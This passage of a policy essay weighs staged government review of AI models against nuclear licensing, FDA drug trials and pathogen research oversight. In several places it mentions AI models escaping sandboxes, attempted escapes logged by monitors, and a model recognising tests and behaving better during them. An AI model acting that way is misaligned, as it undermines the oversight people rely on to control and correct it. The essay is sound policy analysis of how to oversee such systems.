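Nuclear regulators also review a project in stages. A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States can get a construction permit first and an operating licence later, but it may then spend billions of dollars on a plant before learning whether it will be allowed to run it. Since 1989 a company has also been able to get a combined licence, which settles most questions about the design and site before construction. The company must then show that the finished plant passes a list of agreed inspections and tests before it loads any fuel. An AI regulator could similarly settle the rules for containment and monitoring before training, then check only whether the developer had followed them. It couldn't settle as much in advance, though, because a training plan gives only a rough idea of what a model will be able to do, while engineers can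 calculate from a reactor's design how it should behave.

Drug trials show how a regulator can approve something whose effects nobody can fully predict. A company must send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first tests a new drug on people in the United States. It can start after 30 days unless the agency objects, and the agency can halt the trial later if something goes wrong. The first trials usually involve a few dozen people, the next up to several hundred, and the last often thousands. The company then needs approval to sell the drug. Kwon and Casper contrast the plans and results that drug companies must submit with how little AI developers have to disclose before release. Internal use could work like an early trial, starting with a few staff and narrow permissions and expanding both as evidence accumulates. Unlike a drug, however, a model may change partway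 through its trials because the developer retrains it, possibly using code the model helped to write.

### What three gates would cost

Three 30-day reviews would delay a model's public release by 90 days if the developer had to wait for each one. The delay could be longer under the current US arrangement. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that trusted partners usually get a model before the public does, so their trial period adds to the government's 30 days.

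More gates also mean more false alarms. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that each gate wrongly stops 10 per cent of the harmless ones that reach it. A single gate before internal use would catch 2 or 3 dangerous models and delay 9 or 10 harmless ones. Three independent gates would catch 4 or 5 dangerous models before release, but would delay about 26 harmless ones at least once. That may be acceptable if a false alarm means two days of extra tests. If each one takes three months to resolve, as it might at a gate with too few reviewers, the developer would have good reason to object.

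OpenAI's two-week pause in August and its pause from 20 September to 1 October give some idea of how much stopping work disrupts a real company. The pauses followed a break-in, worrying test results and an escape. A review that found the gaps in monitoring earlier would also have caused some delay, but it might have avoided part of these pauses.

Later reviews can reuse work from earlier ones. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies sort the evidence about internal use into means, motive and opportunity. For an AI model, means are its dangerous abilities, motive covers signs that it might misuse them, and opportunity covers its permissions and how well people monitor it. They want a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If staff get access to a model a week after reviewers tested it, and nobody has retrained it, the tests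 of its abilities should still hold, so the second review can concentrate on the change in opportunity.

Safety research would also have to wait at every checkpoint, unless reviewers gave it priority. When OpenAI had to move its paused work on Astra to more secure systems in August, it moved safety and alignment work first. A regulator could likewise review safety projects first, though it would need to check that a project labelled "safety" wasn't mainly a way to make the model more capable.

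Another problem is rivals that the rules don't cover. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a developer that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of ability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not said where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass. Such an agreement would help only among the companies that joined it, and a US law would have the same problem with developers abroad.

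A checkpoint before training delays a company's next model. If the checkpoint comes before release instead, the company loses sales, but its researchers can keep using the model and competitors can't use it for their own research. Companies may therefore resist earlier checkpoints more than later ones, even where the earlier ones prevent more harm. A government that added only the checkpoints companies accepted would probably end up with review at release and a wider gap between the models that staff use and those the public can see.

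### How far the pathogen comparison goes

A virus and an AI model can both escape before anyone has a product to sell. A thief can copy a model's weights perfectly over a network, without the skill or equipment needed to handle a live virus, but then needs powerful computers to run the model. An escaped virus can spread from person to person without anyone's help. Nobody can reliably recall either, so the main lesson of the H5N1 papers still holds: a review just before publication comes too late to prevent harm from a virus or model that already exists.

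Copying can also help reviewers. They can run a hundred identical copies of a model at once, try a dangerous test on one, and delete it without affecting the others. Biologists lack this advantage because no two infected ferrets are exactly alike.

Once a model exists, AI reviewers can test it, so they can depend less on forecasts than pathogen reviewers did. A government that copied "reasonably anticipated" into an AI law and relied on that standard at every stage would give up the better evidence that tests provide. But a test can itself cause harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so anyone who tests a model, including the government, needs containment as strong as the developer's. Unlike a virus, a model may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

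AI reviewers should also find it easier than pathogen reviewers to learn whether their reviews work, because models misbehave far more often than laboratories cause outbreaks, and developers can record the misbehavior. If monitors logged 40 attempted escapes in the year before a checkpoint was introduced and 20 in the year after, with the same monitoring and a similar amount of work, the drop would probably not be due to chance. The attempts that people catch may not resemble the one that causes a catastrophe, but they are far better evidence than pathogen reviewers have ever had.

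Models change too often for yearly re-examination, but the July 2026 pathogen policy's requirement to stop work immediately after a banned result suits AI well. That rule would work for a model that unexpectedly gained a dangerous ability or escaped its sandbox. It might work even better than in biology, because monitors can detect some escapes within minutes.

Frontier AI development also involves far fewer organisations than pathogen research. Federal officials couldn't closely follow hundreds of pathogen projects in many laboratories, so it made sense to have scientists and university committees identify the risky ones. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so a government could put reviewers in each one, and has much less reason to let the companies decide what needs review.

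Because there are so few companies, each decision is also more political. A university that loses a grant has little influence in Washington, but an AI developer told to stop its best model may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and be a government supplier. Officials might be lenient with a company for that reason, or use a review to punish one they disliked. Published reasons and appeals to a court therefore matter more for AI than they did for pathogen research.

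Some of the lessons from biology also apply to AI. Whether there is one checkpoint or three, AI reviewers need to be able to demand a review themselves. If they had to wait for developers to refer models, they would be as limited as P3CO's expert group, which saw only four projects.

Each AI checkpoint would need trained reviewers and working tests on the day it became compulsory, as the long suspension of pathogen projects shows. A government that could properly staff only one checkpoint would do better to start with one and add another when it had enough people to run it.
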